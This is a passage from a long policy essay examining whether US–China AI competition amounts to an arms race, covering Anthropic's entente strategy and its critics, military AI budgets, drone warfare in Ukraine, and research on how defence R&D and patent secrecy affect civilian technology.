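The two versions also differ on selling chips to China. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Washington's approach as maximum acceleration combined with maximum denial of technology, but the administration has let American companies sell some AI chips to Chinese ones. Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece that takes the administration's side. *The AI Arms Race* argues that the sales pay for American research, and that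 the earlier restrictions pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chains. Both sides want an American lead, but the administration's supporters think keeping China dependent on American chips protects that lead, while Amodei thinks withholding the chips does.

The administration relies mostly on the companies to manage AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump told technology leaders at the White House on 29 September to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A few days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Only weeks before, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to open a safety channel.

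### China's version

Chinese leaders relate strength to progress in nearly the same way. Xi's formula is that security is the precondition for development and development is the guarantee of security, and official policy requires every part of the state to coordinate the two. The reasoning draws on a history most Chinese people learn at school, in which better-armed foreign powers repeatedly invaded China in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and the country stayed poor. American export controls fit the same pattern, because a country without its own technology can develop only as far as others allow.

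The development half of the policy is the "AI Plus" programme, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while China expects widespread use to matter more.

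China also makes an offer to other countries. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its political system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. It also asks the major powers to be prudent with military AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and promised help for developing countries. On paper this offer is open to more countries than Amodei's because it doesn't require them to become more democratic, but that also means it does nothing for civil liberties in the countries that accept it.

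The security half includes what the Chinese army calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, direct unmanned weapons and make decisions faster than the enemy. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said such warfare was on the horizon, and the Communist Party's 2022 congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see this as a way to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces, and that the army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

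The most serious objection is that "security" in China includes the security of the Party's rule. The same policy that protects the country from invasion also covers censorship and the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the Party wants control of the most important technologies rather than coexistence. China officially says the opposite, and neither claim is good evidence of what it would do with a large lead. China's conduct at home is better evidence, and it gives people abroad reason to worry about their freedoms, though it doesn't show that China would attack them.

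### How quickly a lead becomes power

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes seven assumptions behind Anthropic's paper. The most important ones are about timing. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people by 2026 or 2027, and the paper gives 2028. Anthropic also claims that an army can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answers that armies took decades to make full use of electricity, which changed communications and logistics more than weapons.

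A recent software project illustrates his point on a smaller scale. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of the code by hand, they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. An army has far more to reorganise. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, export controls give China a reason and enough time to build a chip industry that future controls can't affect.

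Amodei can reply that AI progress has sped up greatly since Ding wrote in May, and that AI can now help with its own adoption. Cyberattacks are his best example, because they require no new factories or drones. Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding takes this as a sign that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. But the defenders had the model first, which supports Anthropic's point about who should lead.

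Ding's argument about adoption is stronger. Anthropic's second scenario depends on China using slightly worse models much more effectively than America uses its better ones. Ding reports that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology and staff between its civilian and military sectors. The AI Plus targets may change this, but they are only targets. He also objects to having just two scenarios, since China could keep up in AI without spreading authoritarian rule around the world.

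Bauschard raises a more basic problem: "leading in AI" can mean several things. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, better drones or AI in more of its hospitals. He accepts that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But he argues that a lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and that AI cannot fly drones until people have mined the minerals and built the factories needed to make them.

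Amodei's clearest answer is an extreme case, in which he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The comparison may hold for three years, but nobody has shown that it holds for several months, which is the lead he fears losing. Parrack's figures are more useful here, because they show that America could run about nine times as many copies of its models as China even if both countries' models were equally good. This is the kind of specific advantage Bauschard asks for, though it also suggests that a slightly higher-scoring Chinese model would not be a catastrophe.

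### Whether a large lead provokes the rival

The entente strategy gives a rival strong reason to attack before the entente's AI becomes decisive, because its stated aim is overwhelming superiority. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly argues that as existing American controls tighten, a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

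Anthropic replies that an overwhelming advantage deters aggression. It probably does once it exists, but it can't protect anyone while the lead is still growing. A better reply is that China would risk nuclear war by attacking the United States, and that it has put up with several years of export controls without attacking anyone. Both facts suggest that moderate pressure need not lead to war, but they are weaker evidence that China would hold back if a plan left it no choice but to give up.

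Supporters also argue that a lead makes cooperation easier. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that China is much more likely to agree to safety measures if the United States is comfortably ahead. This is partly plausible, because the side that is behind gains most from a limit on the leader, but that side will not want a limit that makes its inferiority permanent. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors later needed access to the chips to verify an agreement.

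### Why the winner would share

A coalition with military superiority and no serious competitor could keep the benefits for itself. North calls Atoms for Peace, which Amodei cites as a precedent, a "damp squib" that left the nuclear stand-off in place. That is a little harsh, because the programme did spread nuclear medicine and research reactors. It also shows a difficulty with sharing a dual-use technology, which is that the more useful the technology is, the more the country sharing it has to fear. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States.

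America's allies already have trouble getting access to American AI. In the summer of 2026 the European Union was still negotiating with Anthropic to use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The entente strategy would admit these countries first, because they are rich democracies and close partners. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and asks why anyone would want to give such power to the American military in particular.

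The best reply is that the leader has to share access because it cannot lead alone. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to making advanced chips, and South Korean and Japanese companies supply other parts. If these countries stopped cooperating, the American lead would shrink. They can therefore demand access in exchange for their help rather than rely on American generosity. Companies also have a reason to share, because they want foreign customers.

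This works for countries that have something the coalition needs. A poor country with no chip industry can offer only its support and its market. The coalition needs that support less once it has won, so the coalition's promise to share becomes less believable after victory. A coalition that meant to keep the promise could prove it by sharing now, under binding terms, while its members can still leave.

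### When both rivals follow the strategy

If the United States needs to be 12 months ahead to feel safe, and China reasons the same way, they cannot both feel safe. If both try to get ahead, the result is a close race with more weapons, which Anthropic itself considers dangerous. Tegmark predicts that if the West adopts this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will then cut corners on safety.

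Amodei can answer that he meant the strategy only for democracies. He thinks they should lead because they are more likely to share AI and less likely to use it for repression. This is consistent, but the argument then rests on a judgement about the two political systems, and China's government will never accept that judgement. The argument gives China no reason to stop competing unless China expects to lose.

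The argument also depends on what would happen if democracies did not try for the lead, which is what Amodei and his critics mostly disagree about. Suppose a secure democratic lead is worth 10, rivalry under some agreed limits 6, and a close race 2. If the alternative to trying is agreed limits, and a failed attempt ends in a close race, trying is better only if its chance of success is above 50%. If the alternative is a Chinese lead worth 0, trying is better even if it ends in a close race.

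A more modest version of the argument avoids the problem, because two states can both be strong enough to deter an attack even though they cannot both be superior. Bauschard accepts military strength of this kind. It could also satisfy China's formula about security and development, if China's army did not aim to surpass the American one. Deterrence would protect civilian progress in both countries without requiring either to defeat the other. It would not provide the spare time for safety that Anthropic expects from a lead, so the two states would have to secure that time by agreement.

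The entente strategy is therefore a weaker reply to the claim about arms races than it first appears. The case for it is that winning a race is better than losing one, but the weaker version of the claim is that having a race is worse than not having one. Even if a democracy is right to race against a determined rival, it may develop AI less safely and share it less widely than it would have without the rivalry.

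## The case that AI competition is not an arms race

Some people argue that AI competition is not an arms race. They disagree both with those who warn against such a race and with those who want to win it, since both assume it exists. They think the competition is mostly commercial, armies are one group of customers among many, and a government can compete in defence without treating the rest of its AI policy as defence policy.

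Pascal and Hwang (2019) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI, but expected AI to improve drones and battlefield sensors only gradually. They also asked what countries would be racing towards, since machine learning is a set of statistical methods that can be used to recognise objects or compose symphonies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, makes a similar argument about competition with China as a whole. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, he recommends "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent a conflict.

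### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre provides most of the evidence for this view. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and not a weapon. An army that adopts such a technology is modernising, which armies do all the time.

He then applies Wallace's definition of an arms race to the United States and China. They meet part of it, because their forces are roughly comparable and each plans with the other in mind, but they do not meet its spending criterion. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. Private companies spent far more, but most of that money did not go into weapons, so counting it would make the term "arms race" even less accurate.

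Scharre argues that civilian AI will matter more than weapons, and he uses the industrial revolution as an example. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. But factories also made Europe militarily dominant, and by 1914 Europeans controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A government that remembers this history will treat civilian AI as a security matter, which is what people who reject the arms race label hope to avoid.

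Scharre still sees risks in military AI. He describes the competition as a security dilemma and worries first about speed. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Every army could end up with less control over its own weapons and no advantage over the others. Automated trading has already contributed to sudden crashes in stock markets, where a regulator can halt trading, but nobody can do the same in a war.

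Scharre also worries that armies will use AI before they have tested it properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to meet deadlines, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Scharre expects such pressure to increase when people believe a rival is about to get ahead, and he advises governments to stop talking about an AI arms race.

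His conclusion is therefore less comforting than his article's title. If armies can lose control of their weapons or skip tests without being in an arms race, some of the harm that people blame on arms races can happen anyway.

### An adoption competition

In October 2025, Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI took up about 1 percent of American defence spending. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said. He prefers to call it an "adoption competition", a contest over who learns to use AI well.

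Scharre's reasoning is mostly about how slowly the military adopts AI. He puts the American armed forces at least five years behind the best American laboratories, and perhaps ten. Even if those laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, the lead gives no advantage to an army that takes five years to use the technology it already has.

Some of this delay comes from the status of pilots rather than from technology. The US Air Force gives pilots high status, so its Reaper drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. The Army gives pilots much less status. Its enlisted soldiers fly nearly the same aircraft, built by the same company, and it was quicker to accept automated take-off and landing.

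A competition to adopt AI leaves more room for benign development than an arms race does, because armies, hospitals and factories all have to learn how to test new tools and reorganise work around them. But it can still frighten a rival, because an army that has learned to use AI well is more dangerous than one that has only bought it.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks general-purpose technologies make a country powerful when many of its industries adopt them, whereas the usual explanation is that a country dominates a few new industries before anyone else and collects the profits. A general-purpose technology keeps improving for decades, so being first brings only a temporary advantage. The large gains come later, as adoption spreads, and this requires many competent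 engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. The country that trains those engineers grows faster for a long time and eventually overtakes the others.

Ding's best example is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and American science was still behind European science. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American companies used to make sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so methods that worked in one industry could spread easily to others.

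The United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron, so diffusion may not be the whole explanation. American methods of making interchangeable parts came largely from government armouries, so the case does not suggest that civilian technology does best without military involvement.

In *Time to Reset*, the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence applies the same idea to Britain. He argues that a country that hosts a leading AI laboratory but cannot get the technology into its firms captures almost none of the value.

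If Ding is right, even a government that cares only about power should want AI in ordinary workplaces, and should not give that up for a few months' lead in the best model. This is a good argument against the strict version of the claim, because it gives rivals a selfish reason to pursue civilian benefits. But that reason applies only at home, so it gives neither rival a motive to share AI with poor countries. The AI that a government spreads through its own economy can also be used for surveillance as well as medicine.

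### How the name can make itself true

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of Cambridge in June, collects essays against the arms race framing. According to the university's summary (Bennett School of Public Policy, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, 2026), the contributors think the framing's accuracy matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

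Verity Harding, who leads the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, says this could happen because leaders who believe in a life-or-death race, but do not know where it ends, have only one rule to follow: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she prefers to compare AI competition to the space race, in which diplomacy turned a rivalry into a set of rules.

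The RAND model makes Harding's argument more precise. When racing lowers each state's payoff by 3, a state should hold back only if it sees less than a one in three chance that its rival will race. Suppose officials put the chance at 20 percent, so that holding back is worth 5 on average and racing 4.6. If a year of speeches about an arms race raises their estimate to 50 percent, holding back is worth 3.5 and racing 4. They will now race even though the rival has done nothing new, and the rival will have good reason to follow. But when racing lowers the payoff by only 1, a state does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, so a change of vocabulary makes no difference. Harding's argument therefore works only if leaders already think a race would be quite dangerous.

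There is a little direct evidence of the kind of effect Harding predicts, though it is only one remark at one conference. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan a few days before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant at the conference say that this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

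In the anthology, Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war at King's College London, makes the less hopeful argument that states can get stuck in competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by foreign threats. Wallace would not call these arms races, because his definition excludes build-ups with domestic causes. They may also be harder to stop, because reassuring a rival does not remove the pressure from companies and politicians who want the money.

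Also in the anthology, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle says the arms race metaphor harms countries other than the two powers, because it reduces their AI policy to choosing a side. She argues at length in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that no country makes everything AI needs. About two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so a country's security depends on knowing which parts it lacks and which it can supply. Vietnam, for example, combines a large domestic technology company and research on Vietnamese language models with foreign partnerships. India sells its public digital systems abroad.

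Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns from Japan's experience that such countries lose influence if they are complacent about new technology. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships among countries with complementary strengths, since none of them can become independent in AI. These policies are sensible, but how much freedom they give these countries still depends on Washington and Beijing, which can cut off chips or minerals whether or not the competition is called an arms race.

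### Who promoted the race in Washington

In 2017, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American officials began to fear losing an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies took up the idea. Also in 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

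Defence contractors had a financial reason to agree. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Other companies used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI plan, in support of proposals including data centres and looser copyright rules.

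Some people who promoted the race had nothing to sell. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Several officials who designed Biden's chip controls came from research institutes that took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and they feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. Open Philanthropy gave money to one of those institutes and to RAND. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the magazine discloses.

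A commercial interest in the claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Transformer checks part of it and finds that China's AI Plus programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. This is good evidence against a race to AGI between two governments, but much weaker evidence against a military build-up, because we wouldn't expect an economic programme like AI Plus to include the army's plans.

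### What the budgets contain

Whether military AI is a minor matter depends partly on how much is spent on it. American figures are the easiest to find. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives the Pentagon's requests for autonomous systems, and *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives its request for AI computing. The best-known estimate for China comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who used contracts that the Chinese army published in 2020. The company figures are forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gave investors early in 2026.

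| Spending | Amount | Share of that country's defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| US autonomous systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| US autonomy, drones and related logistics, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |
| US military AI supercomputers and data centres, 2027 request | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |
| Chinese military AI, 2020 estimate | more than $1.6 billion a year | about 0.9% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, capital spending planned for 2026 | $490–520 billion | not applicable |

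Three companies thus planned to invest about six times as much in one year as the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI computing in 2027, and nearly 40 times its 2026 request for autonomous systems. Some of that money is for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but most of the growth in their spending is for AI. The commercial part of the competition is much larger than the military part.

Scharre's 1 percent figure depends heavily on what one counts as AI spending. He took it from a Bloomberg count that was already some years old, and said that the Pentagon has no good figure of its own. The Pentagon's official AI request for 2021 was about $800 million, less than a sixth of what Bloomberg had found for 2020. One percent is about right for 2026, but for 2027 the two American requests in the table add up to 5.5 percent of the whole.

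Official budget lines miss secret projects, commercial AI services that units pay for out of running costs, and AI inside larger programmes such as fighter jets. They also include things that are not AI, because money for "autonomy" buys airframes, batteries and remotely piloted drones. Even the Pentagon's own totals are slightly inconsistent. Its documents allocate up to $54.6 billion to one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is a billion more than officials announced for the entire category. That office received $225.9 million in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls the increase apparently the largest in a single year for any defence programme or office.

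The Pentagon may never get most of the new office's funding, because it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, senators from the committee that writes the defence budget already doubted that there would be another such bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In late November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, said Congress was out of time to pass one and expected a total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

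This makes a large difference to Wallace's test of 10 percent growth a year. The White House budget would raise American defence spending by 44 percent, while a total near $1 trillion would mean almost no growth. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, faster than Wallace's ordinary rate but below his threshold, though outside estimates of China's real spending are considerably higher. On total spending, Scharre's conclusion still holds at the end of 2026, but it would have been in serious doubt if Congress had approved the request.

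### Why a small share can still matter

A technology's share of the defence budget is a poor measure of its importance. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War, so by Scharre's measure it was not a priority either. AI may not turn out to be anything like the atomic bomb, but its small share of the defence budget does not settle whether it is a priority.

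Growth in spending and mutual reaction matter more. The Pentagon asked for four times as much for autonomy in 2027 as in 2026, and some of the increase will probably survive without a reconciliation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the regular budget request, with drones and defences against them among the priorities, and calls for steady annual increases instead of one-time cash. It names China first among the adversaries that justify the spending, but when Lieutenant General Steven Whitney presented the Pentagon's drone budget, he pointed to what Ukraine had achieved. So the United States is not reacting only to China, and public figures are too sparse to show how far China's military AI spending responds to America's.

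The reaction is much easier to see in trade. Since October 2022, American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips, and a Chinese firm that wants the chips for medical research faces the same limits as one that works on missiles. China has responded by working harder to make its own. Fear of what an army might do with AI has therefore shaped an industry in which armies are minor customers, and it did so under the administration that Sullivan served. This is the best argument against the idea that governments can keep military competition separate from civilian development. A small defence budget has not reduced the fear, though confidence-building measures might.

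Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the commercial and military descriptions can both be true. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them.

### What current wars have changed

Scharre wrote his article the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines how wars other than direct clashes between great powers affect military AI. They build simple models of how such a war could lead to a larger one, then judge each step from historical cases and published research. They judge only the direction of each effect, so a "likely" increase may be small.

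They find it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones use commercial Nvidia modules to recognise targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Development that once took years now takes months. Neither side has fielded a fully autonomous swarm, but jamming gives both a strong reason to move towards autonomy, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link to a pilot.

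What armies learn in Ukraine also spreads to other countries. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran's Shahed drones are used in Ukraine, and lessons from there have gone into systems that Iran later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Armies that are not fighting have also moved money into autonomous weapons.

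Rules have trouble keeping up with the military's use of AI. Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, a directive issued in 2012. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate warning that the Pentagon is now combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed to handle.

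Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that any of this makes war between great powers more likely. Cheap drones have made massed tank attacks ruinously expensive, and weapons that favour the defender tend to ease rivalries. They also accept Scharre's objection that much of the new spending may be modernisation that would have happened anyway. They call the added risk of a great-power war plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

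It is no longer plausible to deny that Russia and Ukraine are in an AI arms race. They are identifiable rivals, their purpose is military, and each is rapidly improving its drones in response to improvements in the other's drones or jamming. The denial is still defensible for the United States and China, but it depends on a budget that Congress has not finished and on Chinese figures that are six years old.

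## Whether military money helps or starves civilian technology

If Congress gives the Pentagon even part of what it wants for drones and AI computing, some engineers will spend the next few years on military work, and civilian technology will lose whatever they would have built instead. It may also gain, because people who solve a military problem often learn something that civilians can use. Economists call it crowding out when military research takes money or people away from civilian research, and crowding in when it leads companies to do more research of their own.

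Trained scientists are usually scarcer than research money. A government can double a research budget in a year, but a school-leaver needs most of a decade to become a scientist. Meanwhile, much of the extra money raises the pay of existing scientists or moves them between projects. The economist Austan Goolsbee found this in American pay data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). He concluded that estimates which ignore higher pay may overstate the effect of public research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

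Crowding in mostly happens through spillover and early purchasing. Spillover occurs when research benefits people or industries that didn't pay for it. When an army buys the first batches of a new component at a high price, it also pays for the makers to learn how to produce it cheaply.

### What companies do when defence research grows

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) makes the best-known case for crowding in, the idea that government research spending leads companies to spend more on research themselves. It tests this by comparing industries across OECD countries and, separately, French firms.

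Simply comparing industries that receive more military money with those that receive less would mislead, because governments often fund industries that are already doing well. Moretti and colleagues therefore use changes in defence research funding that they can predict from a country's overall defence effort. When a government rearms because of a foreign threat, aerospace gets much of the money and food processing almost none, whatever the commercial prospects of either. If private research then rises more in aerospace, the military money is the likely cause.

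In the 2019 draft of the study, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry led companies there to spend 4.3 percent more of their own money on research. Companies also hired more researchers, so the extra money didn't only raise pay. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad, which is some evidence that military research can benefit people outside the country that pays for it.

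Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the whole American economy over a longer period. They used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to explain 257 large changes in research funding at five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 changes that Congress made in response to short-run economic conditions such as recessions and inflation. For the rest, they estimated how the economy developed over the next 15 years compared with what would have been expected without the change.

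They mainly measure productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. They also track research capital, the accumulated value of past research minus the part that has become obsolete. The table gives their results for defence agencies and for civilian ones such as the National Institutes of Health.

| Effect of more government research | Defence | Civilian |
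|---|---|---|
| Companies' own research capital, per extra government dollar | up 85 cents after about 5 years, later down by as much as 88 cents | up by at most 20 cents |
| Largest effect on the other kind of federal research capital, per extra dollar | civilian up 93 cents | defence down 34 cents |
| Business productivity in the early years | some gain between years 2 and 8, but not under every method | no clear change for several years |
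| Business productivity after 8 to 15 years | no reliable gain | about 0.2% higher for each 1% added to all government research capital |

If Congress adds $10 billion to the stock of defence research, companies' own research capital is $8.5 billion higher after about five years than it would otherwise have been, much as Moretti and colleagues would predict. But the gain does not last, and at its lowest their research capital is $8.8 billion below what it would have been.

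If the $10 billion goes to civilian agencies instead, companies add only about $2 billion. But Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian research returns 140 to 210 percent, so the economy would eventually produce roughly $14 billion to $21 billion more every year. They also estimate that 1 percent more civilian research capital raises output by about 0.06 percent. Since that capital has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, each extra dollar of it adds about $1.50 of output a year (0.06 divided by 0.039), which is roughly consistent with their estimated return.

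Of the two programmes, the military one would lead to more private research after five years, but the other would probably do more for civilians. The returns used in this comparison are averages since the Second World War, and the next $10 billion may do less. Fieldhouse and Mertens also have no usable figure for the return on defence research, because their estimates vary too much with the method. Nor does productivity include whatever protection a country gets from its weapons, which is the purpose of the defence budget.

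### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that private research increases in the first years after a defence build-up. Moretti and colleagues compare industries, so if an aerospace company hires engineers away from a maker of medical scanners, their method captures the gain in aerospace more clearly than the loss elsewhere. Data on the whole economy include both but are noisier, and Fieldhouse and Mertens accept that military research may take longer than 15 years to produce benefits.

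The type of research matters too. As much as 66 cents of each extra defence dollar goes to development, which turns existing knowledge into a working product such as a missile. Civilian agencies put up to 32 cents of each extra dollar into basic research, whose results are more widely useful. They also keep funding basic research after the rest of the increase has ended.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also discuss a 2025 study by Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico, which finds that increases in American military spending raise productivity in the long run. Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute this to a larger share of public money going to research, but they do not separate defence research from civilian research. Military build-ups have often increased both kinds of research, as the 93 cents in the table suggests, so civilian research may explain much of the gain.

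In the space race, rivalry with the Soviet Union paid for some very productive civilian research. Congress created NASA in 1958 because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had frightened it. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as civilian, and it accounts for the largest part of the extra civilian spending they study. When they leave NASA out, the estimated rise in productivity is similar but less certain. This is good evidence that rivalry doesn't always starve civilian science, but it doesn't support spending the money on weapons.

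Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, study the most successful case of military research. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid American companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and many other projects. Gross and Sampat traced where the inventions it funded were made and looked at what happened in those places afterwards. High-tech industry clustered there, with more new companies and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

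The OSRD was an unusual military programme. Civilian scientists ran it, it funded medicine as well as weapons, and it closed soon after the war, which left its contractors free to sell what they had learned. Washington had also funded little research before 1940. A defence ministry that adds a tenth to an already large missile development budget should not expect the same result.

### What secrecy costs

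Secrecy is the most obvious reason why military research might help civilians less. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measures its effects using a natural experiment from World War II. During the war, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, about one in 25. The inventors could not publish, get a patent or sell the invention freely, and they had no right of appeal. The government lifted nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and a similar one from 1945 for only a few months.

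Many of these inventions had obvious civilian uses. In the class that included synthetic rubber, the Patent Office made more than 60 percent of applications secret in the peak year. Companies responded by moving away from the affected fields. If the share of a company's wartime applications made secret in a field was 10 percentage points higher, the company was about 3 points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s, and a small company was nearly 7 points less likely. Some of the effect lasted until 1960. Companies with OSRD contracts showed no reliable change, probably because they had the government as a customer.

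Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

Later inventors built less on inventions that had been secret for longer. Among companies without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a secret patent application from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by a later patent than one from 1940, after adjusting for ordinary differences between the years. The gap came from patents filed three or four years afterwards. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on work, after which inventors returned to the old ideas.

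The orders worked as the government intended. New technical words from the secret patents hardly appeared in books or other patents until 1945. Gross's evidence supports the weaker version of the claim and puts the delay at a few years. But the delay was short because the war ended, and an arms race has no agreed date for releasing secret work.

The United States still issues secrecy orders. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office must withhold a patent if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 125 the year before, and 6,471 in effect. Nearly half of the new orders came from the Navy. Even after this rise, new orders affect only a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of applications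 the office receives each year.

AI developers also depend less on patents than chemical companies do. They can keep their training methods secret, and the leading companies already do so for commercial reasons. A count of secrecy orders would therefore miss most of the secrecy in AI, including any that military customers ask for in a contract.

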